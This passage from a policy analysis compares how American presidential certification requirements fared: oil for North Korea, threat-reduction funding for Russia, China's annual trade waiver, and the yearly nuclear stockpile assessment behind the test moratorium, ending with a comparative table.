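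Certification had smaller effects. In February 2000, 32 months before the confrontation, it forced Clinton to reveal that he could not rule out an enrichment programme. The condition on underground construction may also have helped American negotiators get access to Kumchang-ni, because the oil money depended on an agreement about such sites. The later determination certified that North Korea was keeping its promises on access.

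The 2002 refusal may have convinced North Korea that the new administration wanted to leave the agreement, but Bush's "axis of evil" speech and his officials' repeated threats to suspend the reactor project had already given it better evidence of this.

Stopping the oil shipments also ended the part of the deal that had worked. Inspectors had monitored Yongbyon for eight years, and North Korea was not making plutonium there while it pursued uranium elsewhere. The administration reasonably objected that a new negotiation would reward North Korea for cheating, and few governments would have kept paying for the oil as before. But stopping it put a monitored stock of plutonium at risk to punish North Korea for a uranium programme that nobody had inspected, and within months Washington could monitor neither.

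### Paying Russia to dismantle its weapons

The Russian programme began after a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. Congress feared that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons, and it authorised up to $400 million to help secure and destroy them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, paid contractors to cut up missiles and submarines, improve security at storage sites and move warheads. Lugar wrote in 2002, in *The Next Steps in U.S. Nonproliferation Policy*, that the programme had deactivated more than 6,000 nuclear warheads. It had also helped to persuade Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the nuclear weapons they had inherited.

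North Korea would gladly have taken the oil without a freeze in return. The money for Russia, by contrast, paid for the destruction of weapons that Soviet forces had built for use against the United States, so stopping it to punish Russia would leave those weapons in place.

A 1993 law nevertheless required the president to certify every year that each recipient was "committed" to a list of standards. Bleek (2002), in *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance*, reports that the standards included complying with all relevant arms control agreements and respecting human rights. Clinton certified Russia every year, although his officials had doubts about its chemical and biological weapons. Elisa Harris, who had worked on the issue in his White House, told Bleek that every agency concerned judged Boris Yeltsin's government committed to complying. Clinton's last certificate reached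 Congress on 20 January 2001, the day he left office, so Bush did not have to decide whether to certify Russia until a year later.

Bush's officials had similar doubts but drew the opposite conclusion. They complained that Russia gave them little access to its military biological sites, that its declaration of chemical weapons might be incomplete and that it had not agreed to high-level talks on biological weapons. But they did not accuse Russia of violating the treaties (Woolf 2002, *Nuclear Weapons in Russia*). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2002), the United States had not used its right to demand challenge inspections or told Russia which specific issues it wanted resolved. Russia's foreign ministry complained that Washington offered no concrete facts.

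The president had to judge whether a country was "committed", because inspectors cannot measure intentions. The proportionality condition in the later Iran act also relied on the president's judgement.

### What the refusal stopped

Bush did not want to end the programme. In December 2001 his administration had reviewed it and called its projects "effectively managed". But according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group that follows Russia's nuclear industry, the law contained no waiver, though several similar programmes had one. On 21 March 2002 the administration therefore asked Congress for the power to waive the condition.

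Existing contracts could continue, but the Pentagon could not sign new ones, so the damage grew as old contracts expired. Digges (2002) reports that the missing certificate affected about a third of the Pentagon's work under the programme. According to Lugar, nobody could start a new project between 16 April and 9 August. The stalled work included:

- better security at ten nuclear weapons storage sites;
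- dismantling two strategic missile submarines and 30 of their missiles;
- dismantling land-based intercontinental missiles that Russia moved around by rail and road.

Digges adds to the list training for guards at weapons storage sites and a visit by American officials to verify work at Mayak, where the programme was building a store for plutonium from dismantled weapons. The administration had refused to certify because it wanted more access to Russian sites, but its refusal delayed the Mayak visit.

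None of these projects involved chemical or biological weapons. Nobody alleged that Russia was misusing the submarine money or that the storage sites were secure enough. The work stopped because a single certificate covered Russia's conduct under every arms control agreement, so doubt about one kind of weapon blocked the destruction of another. The Energy Department's programmes to secure nuclear material had no such condition and continued.

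Senator Jesse Helms defended tying aid to certification, arguing that American aid freed Russian money that Moscow could spend on illicit weapons. That argument is weaker if Russia would not have paid for the dismantling itself. Woolf reports that the Mayak project was delayed because Russia could not fund even its own share, which suggests that much of the work would not have happened without American aid. The freeze also produced no obvious concession, and in late 2002 Congress was still asking whether Russia had declared all its chemical weapons.

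### The long repair

Congress took more than four months to give Bush a waiver he could use, even though leading figures in both parties supported the programme. Lugar blamed the delay on unrelated disputes that held up the bills containing the waiver. Bush signed a waiver on 7 August, which released more than $300 million (Boyd, 2002, *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding*). The waiver expired at the end of the fiscal year on 30 September, and the freeze on new projects resumed the next day.

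The Senate wanted to make the waiver power permanent, while the House Armed Services Committee argued for one year or no waiver. Within the administration, senior Pentagon officers opposed any waiver while Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, telephoned members of Congress to ask for a permanent one, according to congressional sources cited by Digges (2003). The two houses settled on three years, and Bush signed the first waiver under the new law in January 2003. By Digges's count, the programme had been unable to accept new contracts for eight months in all.

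A second set of conditions covered the plant that the United States was helping to build at Shchuch'ye, in the Urals, to destroy chemical weapons. Nearly two million shells and warheads filled with nerve gas were stored there under poor guard, and Lugar warned that the smallest would fit in a briefcase. Before spending money on the plant, the president had to certify that Russia had met six conditions, including full disclosure of its chemical arsenal. He could not, and Congress at first let him waive the conditions for only one year. The House Armed Services Committee doubted that Russia was committed to eliminating its chemical weapons and did not want to speed up the project. Representative John Spratt told Kucia (2002), in *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction*, that there was "nothing to be lost in destroying these stocks", whatever Russia had declared. He seems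 right, because keeping the known shells would not have made any hidden ones easier to find.

Under the general waiver, set out in the U.S. Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate cooperative threat reduction* (2007), the president still had to tell Congress in writing each year what prevented him from certifying the country, why American security justified the funding anyway, and how he planned to improve that country's conduct. The Iran review act does not require any of these explanations from a president who withholds certification.

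The president's power to waive the conditions lapsed again when the three years ran out in September 2005. That July, the Senate had voted 78 to 19 to abolish the conditions. The Arms Control Association's *President Gains Permanent CTR Waiver Power* reports that negotiators from the two houses dropped the repeal and made the waiver power permanent instead. Congress repealed the certification requirement in August 2007, seven months after Democrats took control of both houses. Removing the requirement took more than five years, even though the president and a large majority of the Senate thought it was harming American security.

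Cooperation with Russia shrank sharply a few years later for a different reason. The agreement governing the Pentagon's work there expired in June 2013, and many projects wound down. By then the programme had completed much of its work on retired missiles and other delivery systems.

### Why the waiver rescued only one of them

| | North Korea | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| What the money bought | Fuel oil, in return for a plutonium freeze | Security for weapons and their destruction |
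| Waiver available in early 2002 | Yes | No |
| Immediate effect of the refusal | None | No new projects |
| What the president wanted | Tougher terms, then an end to the agreement | To continue the programme |
| Outcome | Oil suspended in December 2002 | Work resumed under waivers, and Congress repealed the condition in 2007 |

A waiver helps only a president who wants to keep the agreement. Bush and the Russian programme's sponsors in both parties wanted it to survive, so the waiver power solved most of the problem once Congress had granted it. Bush also used a waiver for North Korea, but his officials were already threatening to suspend that deal, and the waiver postponed the break until the enrichment dispute gave him a stronger reason for it.

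If the Russian law had contained a waiver from the start, Bush could have recorded his doubts in 2002 and kept the work going, as he did with North Korea. The lack of a waiver may also have made earlier certificates less candid. Clinton had doubts about both countries. He waived the North Korean condition on enrichment, but he had no waiver for Russia, where anything short of a certificate would have halted new work, and he certified Russia every year.

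## Annual review of China's trade status, 1980 to 2001

From 1980 to 2001, China also paid the same low American tariffs as most other countries only because the president renewed a waiver every summer. Many members of Congress tried to block the renewal, but they never succeeded. Economists have since measured the economic harm done by the threat of higher tariffs, even though China never lost the low ones.

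### A rule written for Soviet emigrants

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging would-be emigrants for the higher education they had received free. The fee could reach tens of thousands of dollars, and it fell mainly on Jews hoping to leave for Israel or the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to a trade law that took effect in January 1975. The amendment denied "most-favoured-nation" status to communist countries that prevented their citizens from emigrating or charged them more than a nominal fee to leave (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*). Despite its name, this status only gives a country the ordinary tariffs that apply to nearly all American trading partners.

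The Soviet Union had stopped charging the fee by then, but it considered the condition an intrusion into its domestic policy and declined the trade status. Romania accepted the terms in 1975, then renounced its status in 1988.

A president could grant the status by reporting twice a year that a country allowed free emigration, or by waiving that requirement for a year if he determined that a waiver would substantially promote free emigration. China received its first waiver in October 1979. In a letter printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Disapproving the Recommendation of the President to Extend Nondiscriminatory Treatment* (1991), the Congressional Budget Office described the waiver as a yearly certification.

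The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Procedure for Disapproving the Renewal of China's Most-Favored-Nation Status* (1996) gives the timetable:

- **By 3 June** the president recommended renewal to Congress.
- **On 3 July** the renewal took effect automatically for 12 months.
- **By 31 August** Congress could pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which would end China's status on the 61st day after enactment.

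The waiver therefore lapsed if the president sent no recommendation, but once he had sent one, China kept its status unless Congress blocked it.

Originally, either house of Congress could block a renewal on its own. The Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision of 1983 ruled out such vetoes, and in August 1990 Congress replaced this one with a joint resolution that the president could veto. An expedited procedure limited debate on the resolution to 20 hours in each house, so the Senate could pass it by a simple majority. This procedure was available every year, unlike its counterpart in the Iran review act.

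### Votes and vetoes after Tiananmen

Renewal was nearly automatic in the 1980s. No member of Congress introduced a resolution of disapproval even in 1989, when the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests a few days after President George H. W. Bush had recommended renewal. *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* (Dumbaugh 1998) attributes the later conflict over renewal partly to Bush's conduct. Bush banned high-level visits to China, then secretly sent his national security adviser there in July 1989. He also vetoed or waived several measures on China that Congress had passed. By 1990 members were using the renewal to protest against both Beijing and the White House.

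Dumbaugh's *Voting on NTR for China Again in 2001, and Past Congressional Decisions* (2001) lists the House votes on disapproval:

| Year | President | For disapproval | Against | Result in the House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | George H. W. Bush | 247 | 174 | Passed |
| 1991 | George H. W. Bush | 223 | 204 | Passed |
| 1992 | George H. W. Bush | 258 | 135 | Passed |
| 1993 | Clinton | 105 | 318 | Rejected |
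| 1994 | Clinton | 75 | 356 | Rejected |
| 1995 | Clinton | 107 | 321 | Set aside by a procedural vote |
| 1996 | Clinton | 141 | 286 | Rejected |
| 1997 | Clinton | 173 | 259 | Rejected |
| 1998 | Clinton | 166 | 264 | Rejected |
| 1999 | Clinton | 170 | 260 | Rejected |
| 2000 | Clinton | 147 | 281 | Rejected |
| 2001 | George W. Bush | 169 | 259 | Rejected |

The Senate never took a recorded vote on a disapproval resolution. Under the old one-house rule, the House votes of July 1991 and July 1992 would each have ended China's trade status. But some members may have voted for disapproval only because they expected the Senate or the president to block the resolution.

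Most members of Congress wanted to attach conditions to China's trade status rather than end it. In 1991 Representative Nancy Pelosi introduced a bill that would let China keep its status the following year only if it released people imprisoned for peaceful protest at Tiananmen and made "significant overall progress" on other human rights. The bill also required assurances about nuclear and missile sales. Secretary of State James Baker argued that conditional renewal would be "tantamount to withdrawal", because American interests would depend on unpredictable decisions in Beijing.

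Congress passed a softened version, and Bush vetoed it on 2 March 1992. The House voted 357 to 61 to override him, but the Senate vote of 60 to 38 was six short of two-thirds. He vetoed a second bill on 28 September, five weeks before the presidential election. To spare private exporters on China's coast, that bill would have raised tariffs only on goods from state-owned enterprises. Its opponents doubted that anyone could tell those goods from private firms' goods. The House again voted to override, but the Senate fell seven votes short.

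Bush won some of his Senate support for unconditional renewal with concessions, and in a letter of July 1991 he linked that support to a tougher line on specific disputes. His administration investigated China's trade practices, seized textiles that it suspected of evading quotas and backed Taiwan's entry into the world trade system. By mid-1992 China had lifted some trade barriers, signed an agreement on intellectual property and promised not to transfer two types of missile to the Middle East. The yearly vote thus gave Congress some influence even though it failed to impose conditions on renewal. The trade investigations may have persuaded Beijing as much as the threat to China's overall trade status did.

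### Clinton's conditions

During the 1992 campaign Bill Clinton called Bush's China policy "ill-advised and failed" and urged him to sign the second bill. On 28 May 1993, as president, Clinton renewed the waiver but issued an executive order that set conditions for renewal in 1994. China had to keep an agreement to stop exporting prison-made goods, and renewal had to promote free emigration. The secretary of state also had to judge whether China had made "overall significant progress" on human rights, including the release of political prisoners and the protection of Tibet's religious and cultural heritage.

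The order satisfied most of Bush's critics in Congress. Pelosi and her Senate counterpart, George Mitchell, supported it over their own new bills, and the House rejected a resolution of disapproval by a wide margin.

In 1994 Clinton renewed the waiver again and stopped linking it to human rights. He could do this alone because the conditions were in his own executive order. If Bush had signed the second bill in 1992, Clinton would have needed to certify progress by China to Congress before renewing China's status in 1993, or persuade Congress to change the law. Dumbaugh sees the episode as a turning point, after which Congress passed no legislation to restrict China's trade status. Members turned to narrower measures on matters such as prison labour and missile sales.

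### Why no president let the waiver lapse

Because of the default rule and the veto, Congress could not end China's trade status while Bush defended it. Neither explains why Clinton kept it, since he could have ended it by sending no recommendation in June, or by executive order at any time.

American companies had a large stake in Clinton's decision on renewal. In 1993 the heads of 340 firms, including General Motors, Boeing and IBM, wrote to him that the threat of withdrawing China's trade status created an "unstable and excessively risky environment" for trade and investment (Pierce and Schott, 2016, *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*). Renewal also had support from both pro-business Republicans and free-trade Democrats. The 2015 Iran deal, which left American companies largely shut out of Iran, had no comparable support.

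China was also useful diplomatically. In 1990, for example, it did not block the UN Security Council's votes on Iraq. Revoking its trade status would have raised tariffs on Chinese goods generally and been a costly response to any single grievance.

China's application to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) led to the end of the yearly review. WTO members must give one another normal tariffs unconditionally. If the United States had kept the review, it would probably have had to declare that WTO agreements did not apply between the two countries. In March 2000 Clinton proposed permanent status for China. The House approved it by 237 votes to 197 and the Senate by 83 to 15, and Clinton signed the law on 10 October. Opponents objected that Congress was giving up leverage over both China and the White House. The law set up a commission to monitor human rights in China, but its findings would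 not affect tariffs.

Permanent status could not begin until China joined the WTO, so President George W. Bush had to renew the waiver again in June 2001. A Chinese fighter had collided with an American surveillance plane two months earlier, but the House still voted down a resolution disapproving the renewal. China joined the WTO that December, and its permanent status began on 1 January 2002.

### What the threat cost

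American tariffs on Chinese goods hardly changed in 2002, but the risk of a sudden increase fell. Before then, China would have faced tariffs set by Congress in 1930 if it had lost the waiver. Pierce and Schott calculate that the average tariff would have risen from 4 to 37 per cent in 1999. Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, calculate a rise from 4 to 31 per cent in 2000. Most of the difference arises because Handley and Limão report their averages in logarithms, and 31 log points equal about 36 per cent.

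Even a small risk of a tariff increase can discourage investment. A firm that builds a factory or finds a foreign supplier can't recover all the money it spent if tariffs rise, so it may wait before investing. A representative of the toymaker Mattel told Congress in 2000 that the risk might be small but the consequences would be "catastrophic", because toys would face a 70 per cent tariff.

To measure the effect on trade, Handley and Limão estimated the share of its US export profit that each Chinese industry would have lost if the waiver had ended. Their formula was 1 − (τ₁/τ₂)³, where τ₁ is one plus the normal tariff and τ₂ is one plus the higher tariff that would have replaced it. The exponent reflects an assumption about how readily buyers switch to other goods. For a product whose tariff would have risen from 4 to 37 per cent, the loss is 1 − (1.04/1.37)³, or about 56 per cent. The average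 loss across industries was 52 per cent.

A comparison of 3,211 industries showed that Chinese exports to the United States grew faster from 2000 to 2005 in the industries that had had more to lose. The difference appeared only from 2002, and only in industries where firms faced large, unrecoverable costs to start exporting, which supports the explanation that firms had been waiting. Other explanations are less likely because Chinese exports to the European Union and Japan showed no such pattern. Neither did American imports from Taiwan, which joined the WTO at almost the same time but had never faced a yearly review.

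Using an economic model, they estimate that ending the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by 32 log points (about 38 per cent), roughly a third of the growth in those five years. American consumers gained as much as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points. Ending the threat also lowered the average tariff that firms could expect, but the researchers attribute a large share of the effect to reduced uncertainty alone.

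For each American manufacturing industry, Pierce and Schott calculated the gap between the normal tariff and the tariff that would have followed revocation of China's status. They then compared employment before and after that status became permanent, using data from 1990 to 2007. Most of the variation in the gaps came from the 1930 tariffs, so Congress could not have set those tariffs in response to job losses 70 years later. Industries with larger gaps lost more jobs. The estimates imply that manufacturing employment fell by about 14 per cent relative to a hypothetical industry with no gap. They found no such relationship in the European Union, which had given China permanent status in 1980.

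Pierce and Schott also found evidence of new investment. More American firms began importing the affected products from China, more Chinese firms began exporting them, and the value of these imports rose by about 19 per cent relative to imports from other countries. The increase in Chinese exports was strongest among foreign-owned firms, which suggests that some American companies had moved production to China. Researchers they cite counted more than 80 companies that announced such moves between October 2000 and April 2001.

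The 14 per cent figure comes from comparing industries, and Pierce and Schott say their method cannot show what share of all lost jobs the policy caused. Trade can also take many years to respond to a tariff cut. *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, by Alessandria, Choi and Ruhl, studies this delay alongside expectations about future policy. Some of the growth after 2001 could therefore have been a late response to the lower tariffs of 1980. But Handley and Limão found no similar pattern between 1996 and 1999, which makes it less likely that the growth was only a delayed response.

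The threat had large economic effects even though Congress never carried it out. Some American workers benefited, because the uncertainty protected them from Chinese competition. But when an agreement offers trade in return for restraint, the lost trade makes the offer less valuable. Yearly review may also weaken future support for an agreement, because firms that postpone investing have less reason to defend it.

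### A review without a compliance test

China had not accepted a measurable limit in return for its trade status, and no inspectors reported on whether it deserved renewal. The law required the president to consider emigration, but Congress could disapprove a waiver without giving a reason, and its debates rarely concerned emigration. One opponent of renewal said the issue was "jobs, proliferation, and human rights" (Congressional Record, 1996). China could not secure its status by meeting one standard, because its critics had many complaints.

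A review limited to verified compliance might create less uncertainty, since a state that kept its commitments would have less reason to expect a refusal. The China estimates can't show how large the reduction would be. The advantage would shrink if the reviewer could refuse on broader grounds, as President Trump did with Iran in 2017.

The estimates are most relevant to sanctions relief, because its value also depends on whether private companies invest, as Iran found after 2016. With China, firms were reluctant to invest even though every president since 1980 had renewed the waiver.

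NE Herald's *US Senators introduce bill to end China's permanent normal trade status* reports that a bill from Senator Tom Cotton and three colleagues would again make China's normal trade status depend on annual presidential approval. It would also make human rights and trade abuses formal grounds for denying that status.

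## Yearly certification of nuclear weapons and the test moratorium

The certificates for Iran, North Korea and Russia all concerned another country's conduct, but the United States also reviews its own nuclear weapons every year. Scientists and a military commander judge whether each type of warhead is still safe and reliable, and whether an underground nuclear test is needed to find out. They do not consider rivals' behaviour in this review.

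The United States conducted its last nuclear test, the 1,054th by the government's count, in September 1992. The Senate has rejected the treaty that would ban tests, and the law that once banned them has lapsed, so a president could end the moratorium about as easily as abandon a political commitment. The moratorium has still lasted 34 years and six changes of president, each from one party to the other.

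### The safeguards of 1995

The Soviet Union stopped testing in October 1990 and France in April 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Congress then passed a law that banned American tests until July 1993, set conditions for resuming them, and banned them again after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 2 October 1992, according to *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022), by the former energy secretary. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which ended the ban under its own terms.

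President Clinton continued the moratorium in 1993. He also ordered the Energy Department, which builds and maintains the warheads, to find ways of keeping them reliable without explosions. This programme is known as stockpile stewardship. Two years later, Clinton (1995) announced in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* that he would seek a worldwide treaty against nuclear explosions of any size.

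Clinton attached six safeguards to the treaty. Most were commitments to maintain what the country would need under a ban, such as the weapons laboratories, the ability to resume testing and the means of detecting foreign tests. Under the safeguards, the secretaries of defense and energy would also certify the stockpile each year, on the advice of the laboratory directors, the commander of the nuclear forces and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. If the secretaries could no longer certify high confidence in the safety or reliability of a weapon they considered critical to deterrence, Clinton "would be prepared", in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and test.

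A bad report would not have ended American participation automatically, and a fault in a minor weapon would not have been grounds for ending it. But senators who feared that the warheads would deteriorate under a permanent ban now had a public promise about what would happen if that happened. The certification did not address foreign cheating. Clinton admitted that existing monitoring could not reliably detect very small tests and promised more research.

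### Who reports to whom

Congress wrote the yearly review into law in December 2002. The current statute, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* in the U.S. Code, assigns the review to the heads of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) and the commander of Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
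|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Laboratory heads and the commander | Report on each weapon type to the energy or defense secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council |
| 1 February | The two secretaries | Send the reports to the president "without change", with their own comments and conclusions |
| 15 March | The president | Forwards everything to Congress, with any comments |
| 30 March | Laboratory heads and the commander | Brief the congressional defense committees if the president has not forwarded the reports |

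Every report must state whether any underground test is necessary. An official who thinks one is necessary must name the test and explain why nothing else would settle the problem. The report must also list tests that would be useful but not necessary.

Several provisions help dissenting views reach the president and Congress. Each laboratory head must appoint a "red team", with experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the assessment, and must summarise the team's findings in the report. The secretaries can disagree with a report but can't edit it. Because of the March briefing, a president can't keep a report from Congress by holding on to it.

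A laboratory head who finds a serious problem between reports must tell the administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons programme. Under the U.S. Code's *Reports on critical difficulties at national security laboratories*, the administrator then has ten days to pass the warning to the president, the secretaries of defense and energy, and the defense committees. The U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability* forbids anyone to punish or constrain laboratory directors or members of the Nuclear Weapons Council for giving their professional views on the stockpile to the president, the National Security Council or Congress. The ban specifically covers senior officials at the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House budget office.

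This protection covers advice inside the government. The yearly submissions are classified, so the public hears of a disagreement only if someone describes it in a hearing or a speech. The findings also don't legally bind the president, who could ignore a laboratory's request for a test or order a test that every laboratory considered unnecessary.

### A rejected treaty and a surviving moratorium

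Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later with the six safeguards. Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who together had served under presidents of both parties, cited the safeguards in a joint statement reproduced by International Information Programs, a State Department office. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Approval required a two-thirds majority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), some members were concerned about the treaty's effects on national security.

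The treaty still has no legal force because it needs ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them have not ratified it, and Russia has revoked its ratification. The yearly review was designed as a condition of joining the treaty, but Congress made the review permanent three years after the Senate rejected the treaty.

The vote did not restart testing in Nevada, because a moratorium continues unless a president decides to end it. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both kept it. The first Trump administration reaffirmed it in its 2018 nuclear strategy, and the Biden administration did the same in 2022. In May 2020, newspapers reported that Trump officials had discussed holding a test. Some advocates thought a test would help Washington get Russia and China to negotiate a three-way arms agreement. Nobody had claimed that the warheads were failing, so a laboratory's finding that they were reliable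 could not rebut this argument.

### What has kept presidents from testing

The yearly review may help explain why the moratorium lasted, but not how it began, since the United States had not tested for almost three years when Clinton announced the review. A president who wants to test on technical grounds has to contradict the officials who know the weapons best, and Congress will have their reports. As far as the public knows, those officials have never called for a test in an assessment, so nobody has seen how a president would respond if they did.

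The laboratories could hardly have given those assurances without substitutes for testing. They simulate explosions on supercomputers and use lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California to create temperatures and pressures like those inside an exploding weapon. They also conduct "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, underground in Nevada. The United States had conducted 34 of these by May 2024. *Hirono, Colleagues Demand Trump Administration Reverse Course on Nuclear Weapons Testing*, a letter on Sen. Mazie Hirono's website, describes two large X-ray machines that will soon record such experiments. Some experts still maintain that only an explosion can prove that an ageing warhead works.

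The effects of the review and of the substitutes for testing are therefore hard to separate. If the simulations had proved inadequate, the assessors would presumably have said so and named the tests required. The substitutes probably mattered more, because without them the yearly report would have given presidents reasons to test. The review added a signed yearly statement that presidents and senators without technical knowledge could rely on.

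Saving money is a weaker explanation. Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, asked Congress for $4.6 billion for stockpile research in a single year, including $910 million for computing and $914 million for laser fusion. But preparing a test takes a long time, with an official target of 24 to 36 months from a president's decision. Even the 36-month figure assumes a weapon from the existing stockpile, limited instruments and a way around legal obstacles. A 2012 National Academies study found that environmental, health and safety rules account for more of the delay than equipment. A president could waive those rules by declaring a national emergency. Without a waiver, a president who orders a test in his second year may leave office before it happens.

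Nevada is another obstacle to renewed testing. The state hosted 928 of the American tests, including 100 in the open air, and in 1990 Congress created a fund to compensate people whose health the testing may have harmed. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada has repeatedly questioned officials about any plan to resume.

The United States also benefits when other countries don't test, because it has far more test data than Russia or China and much better computers. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that renewed American testing would give both countries an excuse to test and catch up. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed. In October 2025 President Putin said that Russia would "respond in kind" if others tested. This reason for restraint could persuade even a president who doubted the assessments, but it would lose most of its force if he believed that Russia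 and China were already testing in secret.

### The order of October 2025

On 29 October 2025, shortly before meeting President Xi Jinping of China, President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the "Department of War" to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, starting immediately. President Putin of Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, as Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) notes. Trump's order was ambiguous. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads. Some observers thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question.

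His appointees had given him no technical reason to test. In April 2025 Brandon Williams, then his nominee to run the NNSA, told senators that he would not recommend testing but that the decision was above his "pay grade" (Arms Control Association, *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*). Three weeks before the post, another NNSA nominee told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the yearly assessment was how to find out whether there was "a technical reason to do an underground test" (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). Within hours of the post, senators questioned the nominee for Strategic Command about it. Defense One (2025) quotes Senator Mazie Hirono's reply that stewardship already ensures reliability without explosions.

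The most recent public account of an assessment came on 26 March 2026 from Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of Strategic Command. Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that he endorsed the 2025–2026 certification and told the same committee that existing methods were enough to show that the warheads were reliable. He did not say the president's order was wrong, and he promised to keep giving his best military advice.

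The administration bases its case for testing on alleged tests by other countries. Two days before Correll spoke, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a Senate committee that the government had "made no decision" on a testing programme but did not rule out underground explosions. According to Landay and Lewis (2026), in *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, he accused Russia and China of secret tests and said the Chinese ones had an explosive force in the "hundreds of tons". (The Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 15,000 tons.) He said this put the United States at an "intolerable" disadvantage. Both governments deny the charge, and some experts dispute it. All three countries signed the treaty and, as Landay and Lewis note, remain obliged to uphold it under international law.

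DiNanno could accept everything in the assessments and still want to test. To answer him, defenders of the moratorium would need evidence about underground activity in China and Russia, the weakness Clinton conceded in 1995. On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off a large chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Engineers placed the charge in a large cavity about 300 metres down, because a cavity muffles the seismic waves that would reveal a test. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with the allegations against China.

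A year after Trump's post, the United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, the government still had not said clearly whether it would. Preparation time is becoming important because a test ordered in October 2026 would take place nine months after Trump's term ends in January 2029 if the laboratories needed the full 36 months.

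Changes in the weapons programme could also alter the assessments' conclusions. In April 2026 Williams, by then head of the NNSA, told Congress that the agency would no longer be "solely" a scientific stewardship organisation and would concentrate on producing weapons. He called the research behind stewardship a "tremendous success", but wants to demonstrate novel weapon systems within two years. Some analysts fear that new warhead designs will lead to demands for tests. The yearly review covers only weapons already in the stockpile, so the law does not require the laboratories to report whether a new design needs a test until it has entered service.

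## When certification holds and when it becomes a way out

The presidency changed parties during every arrangement in the table below. The test moratorium, China's trade status and the Russian programme continued for years after such a change, while the oil deliveries to North Korea and American participation in the Iran deal ended within two years.

| Case | Subject of the certificate | Who certifies, and when | If nobody acts | Who can stop or reverse it | Change of government | Outcome |
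|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal in American law, 2015–2018 | Iran's compliance; whether relief is proportionate and vital to security | President, every 90 days | Relief survives a missing certificate but ends when a waiver lapses | President alone; Congress by law | Presidency, 2017 | Two certificates from Trump, a refusal, then withdrawal |
| UN snapback on Iran, 2015–2025 | No certificate; a participant alleges significant non-performance | Any participant, at any time | Sanctions return 30 days after a complaint | Any participant with a veto | Several participants, including the United States in 2017, 2021 and 2025 | Failed for the United States in 2020; restored sanctions for the Europeans in 2025 |
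| Fuel oil for North Korea, 1995–2002 | Compliance with the framework, plus missiles, enrichment and other matters | President, before each release of money | No new money | President or Congress, by withholding money | Congress, 1995; presidency, 2001 | Survived a refusal through a waiver; collapsed over enrichment |
| Threat reduction in Russia, 1993–2007 | Russia's "commitment" to arms control, human rights and other standards | President, yearly | No new projects | President, by not certifying | Presidency, 2001 | Interrupted in 2002, then continued under waivers |
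| China's trade status, 1980–2001 | That a waiver promotes free emigration | President, yearly | Ends without a recommendation; after one, renews unless Congress blocks it | President alone; Congress over a veto | Presidency, 1981, 1993 and 2001 | Renewed every year, then made permanent |
| American test moratorium, since 1992 | Safety and reliability of warheads; need for a test | Laboratory heads and a commander, yearly | Moratorium continues | President alone | Presidency, six times | No nuclear test |

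Presidents refused three certificates: Bush for North Korea and Russia, and Trump for Iran. Each president had taken over from the other party less than 15 months earlier, and none of the refusals followed a new finding by inspectors. Three cases are too few for statistical analysis, but they suggest that certification depended more on a change of president than on a change in the other country's behaviour.

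The default rule is a weaker guide to which agreements last. The Iran deal continued by default after a missed certification but still ended. The oil shipments to North Korea needed new money from Congress every year, which is about the weakest default a drafter could choose, yet they lasted seven years.

Domestic support separates the cases better. American importers needed China's trade status, senators in both parties had sponsored the Russian programme, and the weapons laboratories had built their work around the moratorium. Oil for North Korea and an Iran deal that kept American companies out of Iran gave few Americans anything they would miss. The pattern fits the suspicion of Andersson Sundén and colleagues that the limit on an agreement is whether anyone at home will give something up to keep it. But the cases differ in many other ways, so six aren't enough to isolate the effect of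 domestic support.

### How a certificate becomes political

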